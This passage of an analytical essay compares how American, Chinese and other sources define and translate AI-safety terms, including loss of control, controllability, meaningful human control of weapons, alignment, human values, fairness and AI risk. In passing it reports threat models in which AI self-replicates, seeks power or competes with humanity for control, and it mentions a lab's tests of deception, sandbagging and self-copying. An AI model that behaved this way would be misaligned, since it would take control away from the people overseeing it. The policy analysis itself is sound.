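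Li takes the second kind from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. The framework is not binding, but it may preview Chinese technical standards and regulations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It describes a model that learns basic weapons science from its training data and can search for further documents. The model could then pass this knowledge to extremists and terrorists, and existing controls would stop working.

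Here the knowledge escapes control, while the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks. The "existing controls" keep dangerous weapons out of the wrong hands, so "control" means something close to what it means in "arms control" rather than the management of a machine. English speakers would usually call this misuse or proliferation. Sheehan and Singer discuss the weapons passage as a risk of misuse, then discuss loss of human control over advanced AI separately. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also lists "Chemical & Biological" and "Loss of Control" as separate areas of catastrophic risk. By contrast, Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an English-language article for the state newspaper China Daily, discusses the weapons passage under the heading "Preventing loss of control".

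This is mostly a difference in words. Both sides fear that a chatbot will help a terrorist, and both can distinguish this from an AI that disobeys its makers. But the classification can affect how people respond. Some of the countermeasures in Li's entry, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, are better suited to misuse and leaks than to a system trying to evade its operators. A reader who expects "loss of control" to mean runaway AI might find this list surprisingly modest.

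The English version of the weapons passage also contains a double negative that reverses its meaning. Its warning that extremists and terrorists may acquire the knowledge "without insufficient management" literally makes good management the source of the danger. The Chinese, *ru buneng youxiao guankong* (如不能有效管控), means "if this cannot be effectively controlled", and Jiang's version of the sentence correctly begins "If not effectively governed". Most readers will guess what the translator meant because the literal reading is absurd, but a similar mistake in a less obvious sentence could mislead them.

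### Competing with humans for control

Li also borrows a passage from Framework 2.0 about AI that breaks away from human control. Framework 2.0 does not rule out a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. An AI might then acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, at the risk of competing with humanity for control.

This is much closer to the American definition than Li's own definition is. Both mention self-replication, but the American experts add deception and self-improvement, while the Chinese drafters add resources, self-awareness and power. Someone who read only the two general definitions would underestimate how much the two sides' fears have in common.

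This passage uses "control" in yet another sense. In the definitions, control is something people have over a machine, but *kongzhiquan* (控制权) here is something humans and AI could compete to hold, as rival shareholders compete for control of a company. A machine that stops responding to its operators has escaped their control in the definitions' sense without taking control of anything.

Translation also changes how speculative the passage sounds. The Chinese heading puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, which suggests some distance from the idea, but the English heading in Li's entry does not. In Li's English text, AI "may" undergo a sudden leap that could drive it to seek power. Jiang keeps the more guarded Chinese phrase, "it cannot be excluded", and lists seeking power as another item, without suggesting that self-awareness would cause it. An analyst judging how seriously Chinese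 officials take machine consciousness could reach different conclusions from the two versions.

An appendix to the framework puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI and recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These are ordinary engineering measures that an American reader would recognise as ways to prevent loss of control. Sheehan and Singer add a political reading, in which the Communist Party sees an AI that escapes human control as also escaping the party's control. That concern may explain some of the framework's emphasis on control, but it doesn't change what the technical measures do.

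### Two tests from international law

Li, a lawyer, also proposes borrowing two legal tests of control, which courts developed to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group. In 1986, the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels it had funded, trained and equipped. The judges asked whether it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place, and found that the evidence did not show this. In 1999, appeal judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test for organised groups, "overall control".

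In Li's summary, a state has overall control of an armed group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. Effective control requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular acts. Li's version of this second test is stricter than the International Court's own wording, which concerned control of the operations. Li suggests that lawyers could apply both tests to AI by analogy, putting "the AI system" in place of the armed group.

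Suppose an army equips a swarm of drones, plans its patrol and sends it to a border, where it attacks a target nobody ordered it to attack. By analogy, the army had overall control of the swarm but not effective control of the attack. This distinction could help a court decide whether the state is responsible for the resulting deaths.

The legal tests are less helpful for deciding whether anyone has lost control of the drones. They establish responsibility after the event, whereas engineers need to know whether somebody can intervene now. The army might have been able to call off an attack it never ordered, or have ordered one it could not stop once it began. If courts used a single test for both purposes, a state could argue that it was not responsible because it had lost control, which would reward armies for supervising their weapons badly.

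The phrase "effective control" could itself cause confusion. The American glossary also uses it, in its entry on "meaningful human control" of weapons, to describe the control that good design, testing and training should ensure. A Chinese lawyer who knows Li's entry could mistake this for the legal test and conclude that the Americans require a direct order for each act.

### "Controllable" has two meanings

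The American experts define AI controllability as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" how a system makes decisions and what it produces. The Chinese experts' earlier glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), uses controllability as a synonym for "human control". Human control requires people to build human judgement into the development and use of AI, so that they can direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate what a system does, and to set up arrangements that make a human ultimately responsible.

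These definitions overlap but differ in emphasis. The American one puts understanding first, so on a strict reading no large neural network is fully controllable, because nobody can fully explain how one reaches its answers. The Chinese experts cover understanding mainly under "transparency" and "explainability", and their definition of "controllability" places more emphasis on the power to intervene. The American experts put the ability to switch a system off under a different term, "AI governability".

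An American who says that a model lacks controllability may mean that its reasoning is obscure, but a Chinese listener could take this to mean that nobody can stop it. Conversely, an American might hear a Chinese promise of "controllable" AI as a claim to understand the system, when the speaker is promising supervision and an off switch. Because "controllability" is the obvious translation of the Chinese term *kekongxing* (可控性), neither listener has reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

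The two glossaries also relate controllability to loss of control differently. Li counts any absence of control as loss of control. The American glossary leaves a gap between the two. A company may not understand its model well enough to call it controllable, but it has not lost control as long as it can direct and oversee the model.

### Meaningful human control

People have argued longest about "control" in the talks on autonomous weapons, where campaigners want a rule that machines must not kill without "meaningful human control", a phrase both glossaries include.

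The American experts quote three requirements from a primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon must have been designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

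The Chinese experts describe "meaningful human control" as a concept from scholarly papers, not an official military term. They understand it to mean that a human confirms what the weapon is about to do at critical points, such as verifying a target, locking on to it and carrying out a strike. The Chinese original requires "final confirmation" by a human, but the English version omits "final". The Chinese text also renders "meaningful" as *you mude de* (有目的的), literally "purposeful".

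That choice of word makes a small difference to which weapons each description allows. Suppose an operator has two seconds to approve each target, hundreds of times a day. The Chinese description seems to allow this, because the operator deliberately gives the final confirmation. The American one does not, because the operator lacks the information to judge whether the strike is lawful. But the Chinese wording is stricter about a ship's defensive gun that a trained captain switches on in open sea to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. No human confirms each shot, though the captain may have made an informed decision about using the weapon, which could satisfy the American requirements.

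The American experts care most about the quality of the human decision, and the Chinese experts about when it happens. Both groups want a person to decide about killing, but they seem to conceive of human control differently, and neither has simply set a higher standard. We can't tell from the wording of two short entries how either group would judge a real weapon.

The Chinese glossary also includes a Chinese government position on autonomous weapons, which sets yet another standard. "Acceptable" weapons must always remain under human control, and people must be able to halt them at any time. "Unacceptable" ones have all five of these features: they are lethal, operate without human involvement throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human prediction. A missile that nobody can recall after launch but that does not learn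 therefore fits neither category. *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), gives a much wider provisional description, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention, whether or not they learn.

"Meaningful human control" is not the official American term either. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the American glossary lists separately. In the UN talks, delegates have also used a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2025), which campaigns for meaningful human control, called the compromise a related concept. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation at a meeting in early 2026 wanted to prohibit weapons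 that did not allow for one or the other.

The campaign group Article 36 (2013) thought that the adjective "meaningful" brought in wider concerns about human dignity, while "sufficient" suggested a minimum. Whichever word governments chose, they would still have to say what the control must consist of. Twelve years later, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group described both competing phrases as an "overarching shorthand" for the human element. It is more useful to think of the translation this way too, because replacing "purposeful" with a closer Chinese word for "meaningful" would correct the glossary but would not settle whether two seconds is long enough.

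Agreement is easier when the control concerns a single decision. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a Future of Life Institute policy briefing (2025). A machine that launches a nuclear missile by itself would plainly break that commitment in either language. It is less clear what the two presidents would say about a leader who orders a launch because an AI system wrongly reported an attack. A human has made and confirmed that decision, but without the sound information that the American experts require for meaningful control.

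## What do "alignment" and "human values" refer to after translation?

Alignment research addresses the problem that an AI system can do the wrong thing even when people fully control it. English writers use "alignment" to mean both following intentions and matching human values, so a translator has to find an equally ambiguous word or choose between the two senses.

### Words for "alignment"

Chinese researchers call alignment *duiqi* (对齐), an everyday verb for lining things up. It is also the word for aligning text to the left in a word processor, and office workers use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. Writers who want to be more specific use *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), "value alignment".

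French *alignement* also means a straight line, as in the rows of standing stones at Carnac, but the verb *s'aligner sur* means to fall in line with someone, as a shop does when it matches a competitor's prices. German writers either borrow the English word or use *Ausrichtung*, the direction in which something points, such as an antenna or a party's politics. The two native Russian candidates are *vyravnivanie* (выравнивание), which means levelling or straightening, and *soglasovanie* (согласование), which officials use for getting every department to approve a document.

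As technical terms, these words all translate "alignment" and refer to the same research, so they differ mostly in connotation. A newcomer might think the French word implies obedience and *soglasovanie* implies negotiation, but researchers who use these terms don't necessarily mean either.

None of the words specifies what an AI system should be aligned with. Writers in all four languages can speak of alignment with instructions, human values or social norms, as English speakers can. The longer Chinese term does specify values, so a translator who uses it for plain "alignment" narrows the meaning. A sentence about a model that doesn't follow its user's instructions would then seem to be about ethics.

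A researcher could call a chatbot aligned if it follows a user's instructions, the user's values, or the norms of the user's community. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write a letter telling her elderly father that she has chosen a care home for him. A chatbot aligned with her instructions writes the letter. One aligned with her values might point out that the letter hides the cost, if she has said that honesty matters to her. One aligned with the norms of a community where siblings make such decisions together might suggest that she speak to her brothers first.

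Even "value alignment" has more than one sense in English papers by researchers from China and Indonesia. In *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) write that it should make a model's responses match "human intention and value preferences", which covers both main senses. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "alignment" for values, and distinguish values rooted in a particular culture from general safety principles. They call a choice "value-aligned" if it upholds a particular Chinese social value in a dilemma, which is closer to obeying a social norm than to following a user's instructions.

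### Whose values are "human values"?

Someone who promises to align AI with "human values" could mean the values all people share, the values most people hold, or the values of the people a system affects. These values can conflict. If a patient wants to keep a diagnosis private and the family expects to hear it, a hospital's chatbot cannot satisfy both.

Some researchers look for a universal list. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts values into ten broad types, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and describes which of them tend to conflict. UNESCO and the OECD have published principles for AI that are also meant to apply everywhere. Other researchers start from the value system of a particular country. Xu and colleagues use twelve Chinese social values, which belong to three levels:

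| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| National | Prosperity (富强), democracy (民主), civility (文明), harmony (和谐) |
| Societal | Freedom (自由), equality (平等), justice (公正), rule of law (法治) |
| Personal | Patriotism (爱国), dedication (敬业), integrity (诚信), friendliness (友善) |

Xu and colleagues present these as values rooted in Chinese culture. They are also the "core socialist values" that the Communist Party promotes and that Chinese rules require AI services to uphold. The list is therefore an official statement of what citizens should value, and individual Chinese people may rank its items differently or reject some.

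The English labels lose some of the original meaning. *Fuqiang*, translated as "prosperity", literally means "rich and strong", and Xu and colleagues explain that it refers to the nation's economic and military strength. They found no direct counterpart for it in Schwartz's scheme, which describes what motivates individuals. *Wenming*, translated as "civility", is also the ordinary Chinese word for civilisation, so its meaning is broader than good manners.

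Indonesia's national value system is Pancasila, from the Sanskrit for "five principles". The principles are belief in one God, a just and civilised humanity, the unity of Indonesia, democracy guided by wisdom, and social justice for all. Supryadi and colleagues shorten these to Religion, Humanity, Unity, Democracy and Social Justice.

The appearance of "democracy" and "justice" on both countries' lists in English is weak evidence that the two states share these values. The Indonesian principle uses *kerakyatan*, from the word for "the people", and its full wording describes wise deliberation among representatives. The Chinese list uses *minzhu*, the general word for democracy, without any such description. The lists differ more clearly on religion, which comes first in Pancasila and does not appear among the Chinese values. No translation could remove that difference, because the two states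 endorse different things.

People in the same country can disagree about values, so naming a country does not specify whose values are meant. Supryadi and colleagues took 1,834 dilemmas from Indonesian news reports and recruited 185 Indonesians of varied ages, religions and ethnic groups to answer them. Five people answered each dilemma by choosing one of four actions. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was between 0.17 and 0.19 for every principle, and lowest for Unity. If the four options were about equally popular overall, a kappa of 0.19 would mean two people gave the same answer about 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

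This does not show that Indonesians reject Pancasila, because the researchers chose hard cases and most of the options were different ways of handling a conflict, such as enforcing a rule, giving way or looking for a compromise. Two people could care equally about national unity and disagree about which option would protect it. A developer who promises a model aligned with "Indonesian values" would still have to decide what the model should do when Indonesians disagree.

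The two teams judge alignment by incompatible standards. Xu and colleagues count a choice as aligned if it upholds the listed value. Supryadi and colleagues assume that no answer is correct and compare the model's choice with the choices Indonesians made. Suppose a shopkeeper learns that a cousin has been trading without a licence, and most people in the country would keep quiet about it. A model that recommends reporting the cousin would do well by Xu and colleagues' standard because it upholds the rule of law, but badly by Supryadi and colleagues' because most people disagree with it.

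Governments can agree on a universal list of values because each is free to interpret words like "fairness" and "privacy" in its own way. A national list is more specific about whose values it contains, but the people who wrote it may not speak for everyone it affects.

### Five values in ten countries

*Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, August 2026) reports how experts in different countries interpret the values that appear on many of the universal lists. The researchers interviewed 14 people from Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia. All of them worked on AI in some way and knew a particular culture well. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context".

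The experts described privacy as something that belongs to families and communities as well as individuals. People decide together what to share and consider the whole family's reputation, and they may care more about knowing who is asking than about signing a consent form. One expert complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual.

Whether privacy belongs to the individual or the family matters, for example, to a company that wants to train a medical model on DNA, because a person's DNA also reveals facts about their siblings and children. If privacy belongs to the individual, the company needs that person's consent, but if it belongs to the family, that consent may not be enough. People with these two conceptions of privacy could agree on every fact about the company and still disagree about whether it had violated anyone's privacy.

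For transparency, the experts wanted explanations that would let people question a system, trace its decisions and judge whether to trust it. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool had predicted rain. Nobody could tell them, and they became uneasy about sharing their data. A technical document about the model would probably not have helped them, although an engineer might call publishing it transparent.

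The experts understood fairness mainly as access and representation. A system might treat all its users equally and still be unfair to people who have no electricity or internet connection, or whose language it does not handle. One expert said, "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". Many also saw bias as more than unbalanced data. They objected that companies and governments elsewhere decide which values and kinds of knowledge count.

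Oguine and colleagues call the distance between a principle's intended meaning and its local interpretation a "translation gap". They use "translation" loosely. They do not say which language the interviews were in or compare the English terms with words in other languages. Their study is evidence about how people understand these principles, and it does not show that "fairness" or "privacy" has no equivalent in Bengali or Swahili.

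It is also better evidence for some differences than for others. The contrast over privacy fits what Hagerty and Rubinov found in their much larger literature review. The findings on transparency and fairness are less clearly cultural. An American patient might also want an explanation to help them decide whether to trust a diagnosis, and someone in rural France might well call a public service unfair if it works only on a fast connection. These answers may reflect differences between users and engineers, or between poor and rich places, more than differences between cultures.

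The study's design makes it hard to tell. Seven of the ten countries had a single participant, and Bangladesh had the most, with three. The interviewers asked for definitions based on cultural context, which encourages people to mention whatever seems distinctive about their culture, and no comparison group answered the same question without that phrase. The study also credits a remark about extended families in Māori culture to a participant listed under Bangladesh, so its links between views and countries may be unreliable. Oguine and colleagues say that the findings do not represent whole cultures and that future research should include non-experts.

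A better test would use cases like the company that wants DNA. Researchers could put the same dozen cases to ordinary people in each country and ask which ones violated privacy, whose privacy was violated, and whose permission would have made a difference. They would then know whether the definitions people give in interviews predict their judgements.

### Is "fair" an English idea?

Fairness raises a further problem, because some linguists doubt that other languages have a word for it. Even in English, the word has dozens of interpretations, including equity, impartiality, honesty and reasonableness, according to *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants. The Historical Thesaurus of the Oxford English Dictionary puts "fair" in eighty categories, according to a University of Pittsburgh site on keywords, though many are unrelated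 to ethics.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka makes the best-known case that the ethical sense of "fair" is peculiar to English. In *English* (2006), she argues that the word has no equivalent in other European languages, or anywhere else except where speakers have borrowed it. Wierzbicka, a native Polish speaker, recalls that her daughters, who grew up in Australia, used to protest in Polish but keep the English word, saying *to nie fair*.

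Wierzbicka's definition of "unfair" starts with people who want to do something together, such as play a game, trade or run an office. They know that some actions are allowed and that others are forbidden because they would be bad for the other people involved. To call an action unfair is to say that it was one of the forbidden ones, that anyone who knew about it would agree, and that the others are entitled to object. The word does not specify the rules.

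Wierzbicka contrasts fairness with justice, which she links to power. A king who punishes the guilty and compensates their victims is just, but we would not normally call him fair, because he is not taking part in a shared activity under the same rules as his subjects. A teacher can be fair but is not usually called just. Wierzbicka also claims that English speakers call rules fair or unfair and laws just or unjust. This distinction seems too neat, since many English speakers complain about unfair laws.

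Her French example is more persuasive. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of things that were *pas juste*. They mentioned cheating at games and giving one person a bigger piece of cake, which an English-speaking child would call unfair. But they also mentioned lying, stealing and breaking things, which an English-speaking child would be more likely to call wrong. The English translation of Piaget's book generally uses "fair" for *juste*, so its readers may think he was studying a narrower idea than he was. By the first test of equivalence, the two words apply to overlapping but different sets of cases.

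Wierzbicka thinks the modern sense of "fair" grew out of "fair play" and spread as English thinkers came to see society as an agreement between its members. She therefore thinks psychologists who list fairness among human universals are mistaking a habit of English speakers for a part of human nature.

### Borrowing, paraphrase and the missing word

In Language Log's *No word for fair?* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman takes Wierzbicka's scholarship seriously but doubts that people lack a concept just because their language has no word for it. He quotes the journalist James Surowiecki, who pointed out that English has no single word for *Schadenfreude*, yet nobody thinks Americans never enjoy other people's failures. Liberman also found "fair play" used figuratively before 1500, about a century earlier than the examples Wierzbicka relied on.

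Borrowing weakens the claim further. German has borrowed *fair*, and a Slovenian reader of Language Log remembered shouting *To ni fer!* as a child. The reader added that Slovenian already had *pošten*, which means much the same but sounds stiff in a playground argument. If so, Slovenian children borrowed a handier word for an idea they already had.

Others offered native equivalents. A French child says *c'est pas juste* and a Swedish one *det är inte rättvist*. A Russian speaker proposed two words, *spravedlivyj* for a fair outcome and *chestnyj* for following the rules. A Chinese speaker mentioned *gongping* (公平), which appears in a chapter title in a Tang dynasty book on government, more than a thousand years old. But that chapter is about how a ruler should govern impartially, so it is closer to what Wierzbicka calls justice.

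These equivalents work well for a child's complaint but are much less useful for translating the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls called his theory "justice as fairness", meaning that the right principles of justice are those people would agree on under fair conditions. In a language that uses one word for both justice and fairness, the phrase becomes "justice as justice". The German version borrows the English word, *Gerechtigkeit als Fairness*. Swedish translators have tried "justice as clean play" and "justice as reasonableness". Like "security-informed safety" in Chinese, the phrase is hard to translate because it depends on a contrast between two words.

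A translator from English into Russian gave an everyday example of this problem. When plane passengers fill the overhead lockers with too much luggage, the translator would say in English, "That's not fair!" A Russian might say that it is not polite, that it breaks the rules or simply that it is not good. Each of these keeps part of the complaint. A longer paraphrase, such as Wierzbicka's definition of "fair", could keep all of it. She wrote the definition in very simple words that she believes exist in every language, so by her account a Pole who had never heard "fair" could understand the idea.

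Her claim is therefore most plausible in a weaker form. Having the word makes it easier for English speakers to complain about broken rules of cooperation, and they may do so more often. It is less clear whether it changes how they treat each other. Economists have studied this with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. According to the economist Bart Wilson, whom Liberman quotes, average offers in different societies range from 26 to 48 per cent of the money. But they vary almost as much within the United States, from 28 to 44 per cent depending on the set-up, even though those players all have the word "fair". Liberman had seen no convincing evidence that language affects how people play. Researchers could test for such an effect by having bilingual people play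 in each of their languages.

Wierzbicka also retells another author's story that shows how easily one can mistake a disagreement for a missing concept. Ann, an Aboriginal woman in Australia, asks her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon because her daughter has been ill and she needs food. Janet refuses because everyone has to shop in the morning and others would want the same favour, but she gives Ann some of her own bread. Ann is unhappy because they call each other sisters and a sister should help.

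Wierzbicka concludes that Ann's culture has no concept of fairness. But Ann may understand the rule and still think that a sister's duty comes first. Many English speakers would agree with her if the sick child were their niece. The story is good evidence that the two women disagree about what matters, but we can't infer much from it about what either of them is able to think.

### Fairness in AI and in European law

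Writers on AI usually use "fairness" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that the word has many meanings but find considerable agreement that equality and non-discrimination are at its core. Their main concern is whether an AI system harms people because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. Wierzbicka argues that the everyday word is not essentially about equality. A father can be strict but fair to an only child, and a "fair comment" on a lazy colleague doesn't involve distributing anything equally.

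This makes the translator's job easier than her theory suggests. In a paper about a hiring model that rejects qualified women, "fairness" often means equal treatment or the absence of discrimination, and many languages have established legal terms for those. The translator needs to know which meaning the author intends. Translation is harder when an author relies on several meanings at once, or when a law uses the word without defining it.

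The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to process personal data fairly. The German text expresses this as *Treu und Glauben*, an old legal phrase that roughly means "good faith". According to Thomas Helbing's *Fairness (Article 5(1)(a) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, the principle is a general duty to consider the interests of the person whose data an organisation uses. The organisation must not abuse that person's trust, exploit their misunderstandings, or design a website so that refusing is harder than agreeing.

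Suppose a bank tells loan applicants exactly how it will use their data, but its model rejects women more often than equally reliable men. An English-speaking engineer would call the model unfair and might assume that it breaches the fairness principle. A German lawyer who starts from *Treu und Glauben* might see no breach of good faith and turn to anti-discrimination law instead. A court could not simply choose the English text over the German one, because all official language versions of an EU law have equal authority and judges have to find one meaning that fits them all.

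## Does "AI risk" name the same dangers everywhere?

People who disagree about "AI risk" may define "risk" differently, or they may share a definition and disagree about which dangers it covers. For example, two engineers can both accept the technical definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity, and still disagree about whether a chatbot that insults the state has done any harm.

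The Chinese word for risk, *fengxian* (风险), causes less trouble than *anquan*. Like the English word, it has both this technical sense and a looser one, meaning simply "danger". Authors in both languages mostly use the looser sense when they list AI risks, and few attach probabilities.

Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who Will Take the Blame If AI Gets out of Control?", 2026) is an exception. It appeared on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that people completely lose control of AI at 10 to 20 per cent. Zhong also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Hinton and LeCun have the same danger in mind but disagree about how likely it is, so translation doesn't explain their disagreement.

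### Catastrophic and existential risk

The American experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks define the gravest risks by severity, without specifying a probability. In the Brookings glossary, a catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even if only temporarily. An existential risk has the same thresholds, applied to the whole world.

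The experts cite *How Much Is Enough?*, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith's book on American defence planning in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, wanted the United States to be able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after a surprise attack, which he thought would deter one. Planners chose those figures partly because more warheads would have added little destruction. They were not estimating how much damage would leave a country unable to recover.

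The thresholds give some odd results when applied to AI. A system that permanently harmed 200 million people in China would fall short of the 20 per cent threshold, while one that harmed 80,000 people in Iceland would exceed it. A cyberattack that disabled half the world's infrastructure for a weekend would count as existential, because the damage does not have to last.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work made the term "existential risk" common, defines it very differently, as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. The weekend cyberattack falls far short of this. A pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity would easily meet the American definition, but not Bostrom's if the survivors eventually rebuilt. A permanent world dictatorship whose subjects were healthy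 and had electricity might be existential for Bostrom, but it would not meet the American definition. An American negotiator and a philosopher could therefore badly misunderstand each other even when both are speaking English.

Chinese experts have also written their own definitions. At a round of the talks in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). A month later, Brookings added nine terms to its own glossary, including "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". Because each side has its own glossary, neither has to accept the other's percentages.

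Chinese writing for a wider public usually emphasizes survival. A common translation of "existential risk", *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), literally means "survival risk", which fits extinction better than it fits Bostrom's example of a permanent dictatorship. An expert commentary on the Chinese internet regulator's website warns slightly more broadly of risks to human survival and development, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

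### The 31 risks in China's standard

Chinese regulators have a much more detailed list for generative AI services that the public uses. It is in an appendix to a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
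| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, spreading pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
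| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers |

Companies are supposed to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. That makes at least 450 questions on discrimination and 400 on socialist values. The political priority is clearer in the list of forbidden keywords, which must have at least 200 entries for each risk to socialist values but only 100 for each kind of discrimination.

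The question bank is in an appendix of reference methods, but the main text requires at least 90 per cent of the sampled output to be free of all 31 risks. In terms of the technical definition of risk, this score measures how often unwanted content appears, not how severe it is. An answer that libels a shopkeeper lowers the score as much as one that promotes terrorism, and a model could fail every question about one of the risks and still pass if it did well on the rest.

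Companies also need a second bank of at least 500 questions that a model should *not* refuse, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refuses every political question would do badly on these.

None of the 31 risks is an AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. The appendix covers only training data and generated content, which partly explains why they are missing. But the standard's February 2024 predecessor from TC260 listed the same 31 risks and also included, in a chapter of general provisions, a sentence telling companies to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. The 2025 standard leaves out that chapter.

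### The dispute over convergence

Some Western observers think Chinese and Western worries about AI are converging. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (August 2024), Sheehan pointed to "mounting evidence" that Chinese scientists and officials also worried about catastrophic risks. For example, Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory and has briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper warning that an AI able to improve itself could lead to catastrophe unless people took countermeasures.

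It was harder to tell what the Party meant when its leaders called in July 2024 for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Sheehan concluded from the surrounding text that they had large threats to public safety in mind, because the clause followed others on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while AI-generated content was in a separate section. Yet an official explanation of the document mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and Sheehan left open exactly which risks the Party meant. China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out "*anquan* evaluations" mainly to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed people's rights.

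Singer found more evidence in the Chinese companies' pledge of December 2024. Like the companies that made the Seoul commitments, they promised to test for severe threats and to be open about their models' capabilities and limits. The Seoul companies put more emphasis on red lines, which are thresholds set in advance for how dangerous a model has to be before they act. Two groups of companies can name the same dangers without agreeing on those thresholds.

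In *Import AI 422*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) saw "almost a 1:1 overlap" between the risks studied by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report on for their own models. The laboratory had tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for abilities such as hacking, helping with biological and chemical weapons, manipulating people and copying themselves.

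Some of this overlap exists because the laboratory borrowed Anthropic and Redwood Research's set-up for one of its tests of deception. Tests with the same name may also measure different things. Clark thought that the laboratory's test for "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities, mostly measured how well models follow prompts. He also noticed that the study did not test whether models follow Party doctrine, although many Chinese companies run such tests.

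Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, focused his reply to all three on that omission. He argued that the national standard is a better guide than the pledge to what Chinese companies mean by *anquan*, and that the standard puts the regime's political security first. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standard.

Colville's best evidence is a set of sample test questions, partly written by a body that played a key role in drafting the standard. The Chinese list includes promoting terrorism, which most Western AI companies would also want to stop a chatbot from doing. But the sample questions treat academic research and public artworks as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism", and advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. English and Chinese speakers who agree that chatbots must not promote terrorism may therefore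 have quite different cases in mind.

He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's model suggested some but also recommended government initiatives. He asked only a handful of questions, but the answers fit the standard.

But Colville infers too much about the pledge from the standard. The standard applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion, so political content was bound to be prominent in it. A company that follows it can still worry about biological weapons.

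### The evidence since then

Sheehan's position has become stronger since Colville wrote. Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks, including unemployment, flaws that spread through open-source models, terrorists' access to weapons knowledge and loss of control. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Hong's examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

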